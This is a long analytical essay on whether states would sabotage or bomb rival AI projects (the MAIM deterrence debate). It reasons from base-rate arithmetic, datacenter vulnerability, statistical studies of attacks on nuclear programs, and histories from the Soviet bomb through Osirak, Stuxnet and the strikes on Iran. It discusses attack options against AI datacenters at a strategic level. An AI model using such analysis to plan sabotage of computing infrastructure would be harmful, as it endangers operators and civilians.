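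Even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms when decisive projects are rare. Suppose a state watches 200 large foreign AI projects over several years, and only 4 of them would become decisive. Its analysts recognise 90% of the decisive projects, roughly the detection rate nuclear inspectors aim for, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). They also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones.

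| | Decisive projects | Harmless projects |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts raise the alarm | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| Analysts see no danger | 0.4 | 176.4 |

Of about 23 alarms, fewer than 4 are real, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 16%.

In the earlier example, a strike harmed the attacker by 20 units and a foreign guardian harmed it by 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of working, it is worthwhile only when the project is more than 22% likely to be decisive. One alarm does not raise the likelihood that high, but a second, independent alarm raises it to 62%. However, a state that waits for two alarms will miss 19% of decisive projects instead of 10%. The second alarm also adds much less evidence if it comes from the same satellite pictures or the same informant.

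Now suppose that sabotage does the attacker only 5 units of harm and works half the time. It is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the target is a real threat is above 10%, so the state acts on every alarm, and about 20 of its 23 targets are harmless. Because sabotage does the attacker so little harm, the state will use it on weaker evidence than it would need for a missile strike. That low harm is also the usual reason for considering sabotage safer, which may be true of each individual act.

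Arnold says that failing to detect a decisive project could be an existential mistake, and leaders who agree will accept weaker evidence for a missile strike as well. If they count a foreign guardian as a loss of 200 instead of 100, a single alarm is enough to justify the strike.

One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford's essay, accepts that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. He does not think this matters much while labs have "terrible security" and frontier datacenters are few, though he expects it to need attention eventually. Lax security does help a watching state tell harmless projects from decisive ones. If its analysts raised the alarm over only 1% of harmless projects, about 65% of their alarms would be about decisive projects.

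### Comparison with an enrichment plant

Governments have some experience trying to disable uranium enrichment plants, which use centrifuges to make reactor fuel or bomb material. An AI project is easier to damage than these plants in some ways but easier to restore in others.

| | Enrichment plant | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Usually one or a few sites | A few very large sites and many smaller ones |
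| Spare capacity | Little outside the nuclear program | A great deal, in datacenters that serve customers |
| Copying | The plant has to enrich every kilogram separately | A trained model is a file, and copying it is cheap |
| Rebuilding | Needs new centrifuges, perhaps from hidden workshops | Needs new chips from very few suppliers, and a large power supply |

The biggest difference is that AI models are easy to copy. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong, so they usually lose only some progress when a run is corrupted. Once training has finished, a copy stored elsewhere can survive the destruction of the datacenter, although the coalition would still need enough chips to run it. Attackers therefore have much more to gain before training ends than afterwards.

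Malicious software may also do less damage to AI hardware than to centrifuges. The Stuxnet worm, built to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI hardware varies more and belongs to many operators, who could turn off the power before the damage spread.

Replacing destroyed chips would be slow if the attacker could also interfere with supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the special memory they need. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block this supply chain for months or years. Blocking it would not affect a project that already had its chips, and it would hurt any excluded state that bought from the same suppliers.

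Money would be a much smaller obstacle. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put spending on computing clusters by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026. One datacenter planned in the United Arab Emirates has a price of $30 billion, or about sixteen days of that spending. With so much under construction, the coalition could partly replace a lost site with others that were nearly ready. Electricity is harder to get quickly. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that getting power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States.

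### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

People who think attacks would work stress how vulnerable each datacenter is. Hendrycks and Khoja say the largest are too big and too hot to put underground easily. Brookings lists defences such as reinforced buildings and anti-drone jamming, but considers them costly and perhaps unreliable against sustained attacks by cheap drones. Edouard Harris, a co-author of the Gladstone report, told TIME that dozens of sites might be impossible to retrofit with the security they need. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that now is an especially important time to improve security because operators are building so quickly.

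Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of targets without nuclear weapons, but this doubt is about the whole set of sites rather than any one of them. It is quite possible that nobody can destroy all the datacenters, even though nobody can protect any single one. The important comparison is between how many datacenters the guardian needs and how many the coalition has.

Suppose the guardian needs five large sites and an attack on any one site has an 80% chance of destroying it. If the coalition has only five, an attack on all of them is almost certain to stop the work, because losing one is enough. If the coalition has thirty suitable sites, the attacker has to destroy at least 26. Even if it attacks all thirty at once, it has only about a one-in-four chance of destroying that many.

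Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two researchers at the US Naval War College, counts more than ten thousand datacenters worldwide, but suggests that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen "megacampuses". Developers are planning an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana. Not all of these megacampuses would suit a guardian. If Harris is right about retrofitting, some could never be made secure enough, and the coalition would have to take the others from paying customers. The number of usable substitutes might be closer to ten than to thirty. With ten sites, the attacker would need to destroy six, and in the same example would have about a 97% chance of success.

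A coalition spread over several countries would have more sites, and some would be easier to attack. Norway is getting an 840-megawatt Google campus, and agreements that President Trump announced in 2025 could put frontier datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Modern War Institute article says that being inside a large country like the United States or China gives a datacenter some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Sites in the Gulf lack this protection, as Iran showed in March 2026. An excluded state could hit a foreign site with less risk than one in Indiana, but it would accomplish little if the coalition had kept the guardian's training at home. The coalition would do best to use its foreign sites for spare capacity and ordinary customers.

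### When only missiles are left

Better security could leave only the more dangerous forms of attack. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that AI projects could use many AIs to find and repair flaws in their own software, and better surveillance to catch saboteurs. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to fire ballistic missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a state whose rival has begun to hide its AI work. The state wrongly concludes that a particular datacenter is training the rival's most advanced system, fires on it, and risks a nuclear war.

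Even imperfect defences could stop some excluded states from disabling a rival's project, either by keeping them out or by limiting the damage they could do once inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even in wars involving the leading cyber powers, few cyberattacks have had a large effect, so some states may already be closer than they think to being unable to disable a project.

Good security could provoke a missile strike, but the excluded state can also do nothing. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile it could fire at the United States that the Americans would know was not nuclear, which might make China especially reluctant to try. Good security would probably prevent many more attacks than it provoked. Any remaining missile strikes would come from the states most certain that the guardian would destroy them, and those states would be the hardest to dissuade.

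A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford's essay proposes threatening any large underground datacenter while it is still being built, which would partly address the problem of hardened sites. The attacker would face weaker defences at that stage, but would know even less about the building's purpose.

### Would a Chinese attack succeed?

According to Delaney's IAPS paper, China might succeed in slowing American AI because the computing power sits in relatively few places and is easy to damage. Protecting it would take time, during which China might catch up. The most extreme option he lists, a nuclear explosion high above the United States, might set AI back by years, but it would damage much of American society along with the datacenters. The United States would be more likely to accept a slowdown if China offered to limit its own AI too. If China kept racing while it sabotaged its rival,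 it would probably provoke escalation.

He also gives reasons for doubt. The Americans might carry on in underground datacenters or spread the training across many sites. China might never make a serious attempt, since more of its influential people seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. It might also trust that it could copy each American advance soon afterwards. Wildeford and Delaney add that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Such a threat could deter China from an attack it was technically able to carry out, especially if it doubted the attack would work.

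The reasons an attack might succeed apply more to the present than to the future. A Chinese attack is most likely to work before the United States has built hidden, protected or widely dispersed sites, but that is also when China would have the least evidence that the American project would be decisive.

### How much delay is enough

In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. Delaney's test of a serious campaign is whether it delays the rival project by six months. Such a delay to the American project would therefore have closed the gap if China's own work had continued undisturbed. If American retaliation had then delayed China by four months, China would have ended up four months behind.

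The length of the delay depends on what the attacker damages. Developers who lose a training run can start again from a saved version. If they lose one site, they have to move the work, and if they lose most of their large sites, they need new chips and power supplies, which could take years. An excluded state that will only use sabotage is probably limited to the shorter delays, and it cannot rely on repeating them, because the coalition will improve its defences after each attack. If the first attack delays the project by six months and each later one by half as much as the one before, the total delay never reaches a year.

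Delaying a rival's project by six months can be enough for a close competitor, provided that the competitor catches up before the rival begins recursive self-improvement. After that point, even a lead of a few weeks could grow very large. The competitor might prefer to steal the trained model, since it could gain the same six months without destroying anything.

A delay can also help a state that mainly fears the coalition will lose control of its AI. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that deterrence could buy time to solve technical safety problems and prepare society. The excluded state would benefit from this without catching up, but only if the coalition used the time for safety work. A coalition that had lost six months might instead test its guardian less to make up the time.

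A state that is several years behind and wants only to avoid living under a foreign guardian gains little from a six-month delay unless it can use the time to negotiate. The attack would show that the project was vulnerable, which might make the coalition more willing to offer concessions. It would also give the coalition a reason to distrust any inspectors the state sent.

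## Statistical studies of who attacks and when

Nobody has attacks on AI projects to count, so the statistical evidence comes from nuclear programs and from wars in general.

### Which rivals attack nuclear programs

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs. It covers 1941 to 2000 and examines when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration includes cases where a leader approved a strike that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

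Attacks on nuclear programs have been rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen since 1941. The ones he describes from before 2001 hit only the German, Iraqi and Iranian programs. At least six states in his survey considered attacking but did not.

Three things made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking: a history of violent conflict with the country building the bomb, an authoritarian government in that country, and different foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006). If this is a logistic regression coefficient, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, violent conflict multiplies the odds of an attack or of considering one by about 17. That would raise a 0.5% chance to about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 38%. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis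 in 2020 using Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same coefficient, which confirms the arithmetic but not the coding of the cases.

Part of the effect of violent conflict may also arise because countries at war bomb each other's industry anyway. Fuhrmann says that Iraq's raids on the Iranian reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Iraq might have bombed the site even if it had not feared an Iranian nuclear weapon.

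Every country without nuclear weapons that was attacked was undemocratic, although four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, also built or considered building a bomb. Fuhrmann argues that autocrats face fewer constraints at home, so other states expect them to behave more dangerously with nuclear weapons. However, Australia, Britain and France were also allies of the United States, the country best able to attack them. The study takes shared interests into account, but with so few attacks it is hard to separate the effect of democracy from the effect of having powerful allies.

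### Retaliation and condemnation

Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Many other measures of an attack's consequences for the attacker or its chance of success were also statistically insignificant. In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

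This is surprising, because leaders have often given such costs as their reason for holding back. Fuhrmann himself says the United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected military costs to be too high, and that Indian officials feared international condemnation if they bombed Pakistan.

The discrepancy may arise because the countries that would be most dangerous with nuclear weapons are often the ones that can retaliate hardest without them. The danger encourages an attack, while the prospect of retaliation discourages it. If a study measures the danger imperfectly, the two effects can cancel out, and retaliation will seem to make no difference. The sample may also be too small to detect a real effect. For both reasons, the lack of a measured effect doesn't show that leaders ignore retaliation.

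### Attacks near the end of a program

A rivalry can last for decades, so knowing which rivals attack does not tell us when they will attack. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe tested whether attackers wait until a program is close to producing a bomb. They started with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and added the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Israel's strike on Syria in 2007. They removed a Pakistani plan from 1984 to retaliate against India, and the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which they consider punishment rather than prevention.

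One study of attacks on nuclear programs counted a program as near success if American intelligence thought it might produce a weapon within four years. Its peacetime data contain 219 cases, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. States attacked in about 6% of cases where success seemed near and 1.9% where it seemed further off. They were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

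At those rates, 219 cases contain between 4 and 13 attacks, so coding a few cases differently could change the results a lot. Bas and Coe also use American estimates even when the potential attacker was another country, and they had to infer some recent cases because the records are still secret. They report that leaving out the most doubtful cases does not change their results qualitatively.

The two best-known peacetime raids do not fit the pattern. Bas and Coe classify Iraq's nuclear program before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and Syria's before the 2007 raid, as far from success, because neither country had completed a suitable reactor. Israel may have attacked because doing so would soon become harder, even though a bomb was not imminent. An excluded state might similarly attack an AI project before the coalition finished its defences, even if the guardian itself was years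 away.

### Strong states and weak targets

In the model in *Unfair fights* (Schub 2017), a dominant state will attack over a fairly small shift in power, whereas a state facing an equal will attack only over a large one. In a standard bargaining model, how evenly matched the two states are before the shift has no effect on how large it must be to cause a war. Schub's model differs by assuming that a state loses less by fighting a weak country than a strong one, and that leaders who dislike risk are more willing to fight when they can predict who will win.

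Schub's poster on the research covers 113 pairings of rivals in which one had a nuclear program. It measures relative strength by each rival's share of their combined military spending. Egypt had about 44% in its rivalry with Iraq between 1976 and 2002, which made the two roughly equal. The estimated chance of preventive conflict in a pair like this is 16%. The United States had about 98% in its rivalry with Iraq between 1987 and 2000, and a gap that large raises the estimate by 21 percentage points, to about 37%. These estimates cover whole episodes, which can last decades, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages from Bas and Coe.

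One limitation, according to the poster, is that power shifts do not happen at random. A country may start a nuclear program because it has a much stronger enemy. The United States is also one side of many very unequal pairs, so some of the effect may come from American foreign policy rather than from inequality itself.

Schub's results contradict power-transition theory, which predicts war between near-equals. They also fit poorly with Fuhrmann and Kreps, who found that cost and military success had weak effects. However, the two studies measure different things. Fuhrmann and Kreps look at strikes on nuclear facilities and serious plans for them, while Schub looks at preventive conflict between rivals, which need not begin with an attack on a nuclear facility.

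### Expected power and war in general

An expected power shift is hard to measure because it is a belief. Two states may be equally strong for ten years, but if the leaders of one think the other is about to pull ahead, they have a motive for preventive attack that won't show up in counts of tanks or factories.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson forecast each state's future power with a statistical model and used the forecasts to represent what leaders expected. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory of preventive war, although Douglas Lemke's earlier test, *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), found little support for it.

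How studies measure shifts in power may explain some of this disagreement. A test based on past shifts will miss leaders who correctly foresaw one and attacked before it happened. If the attack succeeded, the data show a war with no shift in power. Using forecasts reduces this problem, but the forecasts may not match what leaders believed. A model fitted to earlier changes in national power would also be a poor guide to an announced guardian, because no country's power has changed in that way before.

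The nuclear studies use the existence of a weapons program as a sign that power may shift, which avoids the need to forecast national power. This is reasonable, but it treats a program that would barely alter a rivalry much like one that would transform it. Bas and Coe add the time remaining until the program produces a weapon, which helps to explain when states attack. But the data still might not distinguish a leader who expected to lose a border dispute from one who expected to lose the country.

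### The programs that never started

The nuclear data have a serious selection problem, because a country that gives up on a bomb for fear of attack leaves no program to study. Suppose 100 countries want a bomb. Half have a rival with a 90% chance of attacking their program, and the other half have a rival with a 10% chance. If fear stops 40 of the 50 countries in the first group, 60 programs remain, and rivals attack about 14 of them, or 23%. If all 100 countries had gone ahead, rivals would have attacked about 50%.

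Data of this kind understate how willing states are to attack, but not necessarily the danger to projects that go ahead, because governments that start a program may have good reason to think they can hide or defend it. Singh, writing about threats against Iran for the Observer Research Foundation in India, similarly argues that a weak state that pursues a bomb knowing rivals may attack has already shown that it is not easily deterred.

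If companies do most of the work first, the governments in an AI coalition may not have gone through this filter. A larger share of the projects that rivals would want to attack would then get started than in the nuclear case.

Potential attackers also choose their targets. Fuhrmann notes that Israel needed to destroy only one main facility in Iraq and one in Syria, and neither country was about to build a weapon. Countries with many protected sites are harder to attack, so they are less likely to be among the recorded cases. A high success rate in past attacks would therefore be very weak evidence about how an attack on a coalition with thirty datacenters would go.

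The records of plans are incomplete too. Historians can find a rejected plan only if someone wrote it down and a government later released the document, and some governments release far more than others. The studies therefore probably undercount serious plans, which would mean that states decided against attacking more often than the data show.

### Targets with nuclear weapons

Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets without nuclear weapons, so almost none of the targets in their sample could have retaliated with them. Pakistan's 1984 plan to attack India is a partial exception, because India had tested a nuclear device ten years earlier. None of the countries attacked had an ally clearly committed to using nuclear weapons to defend it. The United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, when each had a defence treaty with a nuclear power, but it attacked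 neither.

Fuhrmann separately mentions three peacetime cases in which people or governments considered attacking a nuclear-armed state but no attack followed. Some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered striking China during their 1969 border crisis, and Libya hoped to strike Israel in 1981. The only attack he describes on a nuclear site in a nuclear-armed state came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed.

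Three cases without an attack are too few to establish that nuclear weapons protect a project. Even if the chance of attack had been 63% in each case, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no attack in all three. But the small sample is no reason to ignore nuclear retaliation. Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that retaliation does not deter attackers is almost entirely about conventional retaliation, which would be a small part of what an excluded state had to fear from a nuclear-armed coalition.

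### The predictors in an AI rivalry

An American-led project has some of the features that precede attacks, but a Chinese project would have more of them.

| Predictor | China is excluded from an American-led project | The United States is excluded from a Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| Past violent conflict | Weak: they last fought directly in Korea, in 1950–53 | Weak, for the same reason |
| Authoritarian builder | Absent | Present |
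| Different foreign policy interests | Present | Present |
| Attacker much stronger than the builder | Absent | Mostly absent |
| Project near completion | Present, if China believes the announcement | Present, if American intelligence detects it |
| Builder without nuclear weapons | Absent | Absent |

If Russia were the excluded state, the left-hand column would be much the same, except that Russia and the United States have never fought a declared war, and Russia would be weaker relative to the coalition.

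The second row depends on how the potential attacker sees the builder. Democracy may reassure other democracies, but China's leaders might consider an elected government less reliable because the next election could replace it. If they did, the fact that democratic nuclear programs were safe from attack would be weak evidence that a democratic AI project would be too.

In the poster, Schub calls the results good news for the United States and China, because between near-equals only a large power shift should make bargaining fail. That is reassuring about ordinary economic growth, but a guardian would be such a shift. Burdette and Demelash based their low estimate of the risk on three scenarios for war over AGI, not on a rate of past attacks.

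A forecaster could start with the 6% that Bas and Coe found for nuclear programs near success. For an AI coalition, the figure should be adjusted down because the builder could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and up because rivals would lose more to a guardian than to a single foreign bomb. The increase might be larger than the decrease if leaders expected to lose their independence, but the studies contain no cases for estimating either.

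The 6% is also a poor basis for estimating the risk of sabotage. Fuhrmann and Kreps define an attack as the use of force against a facility, and their data end in 2000, before Stuxnet. An excluded state that would never risk bombing a datacenter might still corrupt its software, and these studies give no rate for that kind of sabotage.

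## Nuclear programs that were attacked and those that were spared

For several nuclear programs, historians have enough records to tell what leaders thought they knew when they decided whether to attack, and what they expected to gain. Counts of attacks don't show either. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese programs but attacked neither. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iran has faced sabotage and then two bombing campaigns.

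### The Soviet Union, 1945–1950

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. American officials knew that the Soviet Union wanted them too, but not how close it was to building one. In 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped for a world authority with sole control of atomic weapons. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it join. He expected the threat to be enough, but he was willing to see it carried out. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it.

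Similar ideas circulated inside the government. The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* that officials took preventive war seriously because they saw their nuclear advantage shrinking. According to the military historian Gentile, leaders were often cryptic about preventive war because striking first went against a powerful American ideal, but the idea still influenced postwar planning. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called in an August 1950 speech for a war to compel cooperation for peace, the State Department disowned his remarks. A week later, President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

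The United States also had practical reasons for restraint. It had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949, according to the historian Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the Soviet Union would not be beaten even if atomic bombs hit seventy of its cities. The Soviet army could also have occupied much of Western Europe during such a war. By the time the United States had several hundred bombs, the Soviets had some too, so a preventive war would have put American cities at greater risk.

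The Soviet Union was an excluded state in these years, and its conduct may be the better guide. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The Soviets rejected the plan. Their agents inside the American project included the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who copied the bomb's design, but none is known to have tried to sabotage the work. Stalin chose to steal the technology and catch up, while his army in Europe deterred an attack.

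That choice made sense because American bombs could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The leaders of a state facing a guardian might have similar spies and be just as willing to steal, but have much less time to use a stolen design.

### China, 1963–1964

President Kennedy was more alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb than most of his experts were. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration did much more than talk about the threat. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act.

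In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China, including propaganda, sabotage by Nationalist Chinese from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, though remembered as a hawk, wrote in the covering memo that overt force was "unrealistic". China might retaliate, the fighting might spread, or China might give in and later go back on its word. He and his colleagues thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

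American officials therefore approached the Soviets repeatedly. Bundy raised the Chinese nuclear program with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, but the ambassador changed the subject. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said China would be more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because countries without them shouted the loudest.

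Kennedy also wished aloud for "an anonymous airplane" that could destroy the Chinese facilities. The closest available option was a commando raid. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington in September 1963 and asked for American transport and technical help to carry it out. Kennedy, who had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing, asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the plant at Baotou without being shot down.

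The raid might have hit the wrong site. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other country's had, and mistook the plant at Baotou, which made an intermediate uranium product, for a plutonium reactor. They thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from complete, but it produced highly enriched uranium in January 1964. By April, workers elsewhere had made the first nuclear components for a bomb, so destroying Baotou that spring would probably have done little to delay the first test.

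Nobody on the civilian side had studied an attack in detail until Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was given the job. His first studies, in 1963, dealt with what a Chinese bomb would change, and he concluded that it would change little. American forces could reach China while China could not reach America, so the Chinese would remain cautious. His study of an attack followed in April 1964. It found several objections:

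- The United States might not know where all the targets were.
- Bombing would require a great many flights, and the Nationalists could damage a facility but not destroy it completely.
- China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground behind better air defences.

Johnson did see benefits in preventing a Chinese bomb, since India would have less reason to build one and Japan might not follow. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later argued that Johnson had underestimated the danger, since losing two or three of its largest cities would damage the United States far more than the same loss would damage China. But most of the officials Johnson consulted seem to have agreed with him.

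On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a bomb was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. He was running for election as the peace candidate and did not want a war with China over Vietnam. Ten days later, Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador again and found that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested on 16 October, seven weeks after the United States had estimated that it would not do so before the end of the year.

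The disasters Kennedy had feared did not follow. China did not attack its neighbours under cover of its bomb, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years. Johnson's worry about a chain reaction was partly right, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. "Undoubtedly" is too strong for an attack that never happened, but the mistake about Baotou makes it hard to believe that one would have succeeded cleanly.

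### Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later called Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different type, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly described the purchase as the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and Israeli leaders had good reason to believe him.

Israel first tried to stop Iraq's Osiraq reactor project through diplomatic pressure, as the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* describes, and through sabotage. According to Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in 1979 that damaged the reactor's cores, and they may have murdered three engineers working for Iraq. The project continued. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor in less than two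 minutes, before it had started operating.

The raid's urgency depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Reiter collects several estimates. The last column here assumes that a bomb takes 8 kilograms, the standard amount international inspectors use, and that nobody noticed the plutonium being diverted.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
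|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |

Israel, which had the most to fear from an Iraqi bomb, thought Iraq could build one in an eighth of the time the CIA thought it would take. Reiter doubts that Iraq could have made one at Osirak. French technicians worked at the site every day, and diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods. France could have responded to a diversion by cutting off the fuel.

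The raid on Osirak led Saddam to release his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and tell him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, because Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

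Jeremy Tamsett makes the strongest case for the raid, though Reiter, who describes his argument, disputes it. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, ten years after the raid, and Tamsett thinks this was because the raid forced it to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which was harder. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route, so Iraq lost nothing by abandoning it. Enough material alone would not have given Iraq a bomb either, because its engineers had not finished designing one.

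Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret weapons program but also forced it onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Reiter, relying on an Iraqi scientist whose reliability others have questioned, says Saddam had already ordered a weapon in 1979. If he had, the raid enlarged a program instead of creating one. On either account, Iraq had a hidden weapons program after the reactor was destroyed.

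Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped him. Much of the raid's reputation therefore depends on a war that Israel could not have foreseen, which other countries fought because Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

Israel faced few consequences for the attack. On 19 June 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the raid as a violation of the UN Charter, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspectors. The resolution imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for it and delayed delivery of some fighter jets to Israel for a few months, but in 1991 its defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thanked the pilots. If China or Russia bombed an AI project, it could veto even a condemnation without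 sanctions.

### Stuxnet, 2007–2010

By the mid-2000s, Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz. The American government wanted to slow the enrichment without another war and to persuade Israel not to bomb the plant. In 2010, security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm, which had spread far beyond Iran. It damaged centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created the worm together, but neither government has officially admitted this.

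The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Officials in the Obama administration told the Times that the whole campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by eighteen months to two years. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the effect was much smaller, because Iran kept accumulating enriched uranium and its engineers learned from the attack how to protect their equipment.

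The lost machines alone cannot explain a two-year delay. Only about 4,000 centrifuges were running, so if 1,000 of them had stood idle for a year, Iran would have lost about three months' output. The two-year estimate has to include time spent looking for faults and putting off expansion, which outsiders can't measure and officials had an interest in exaggerating.

Stuxnet achieved what Kennedy had wanted from his anonymous airplane. It damaged the plant without killing anyone, and Iran did not respond with war. In the years that followed, American banks suffered cyberattacks that many officials saw as retaliation, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over them. Those attacks were minor compared with what Iran might have done after an air raid.

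### The strikes on Iran, 2025–2026

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing that morning. The United States joined later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. The inspectors still don't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is.

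President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. A preliminary American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay at only a few months. In July 2025 a Pentagon spokesman estimated it at one to two years, probably closer to two. The assessments partly measured different things, since a centrifuge hall may take years to rebuild, while a country with hidden machines and enough uranium could make a bomb much sooner.

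The main problem is Iran's enriched uranium. Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. By the IAEA's standard, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2026 the agency still could not say where it was. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) adds that the agency has lost track of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Some of the uranium may be under rubble. If Iran moved the rest in time, the strikes destroyed the factories but not the uranium they had produced.

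On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that the new attacks also hit nuclear facilities. The opening strikes of the new war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides have not reached a settlement, and talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work never really started.

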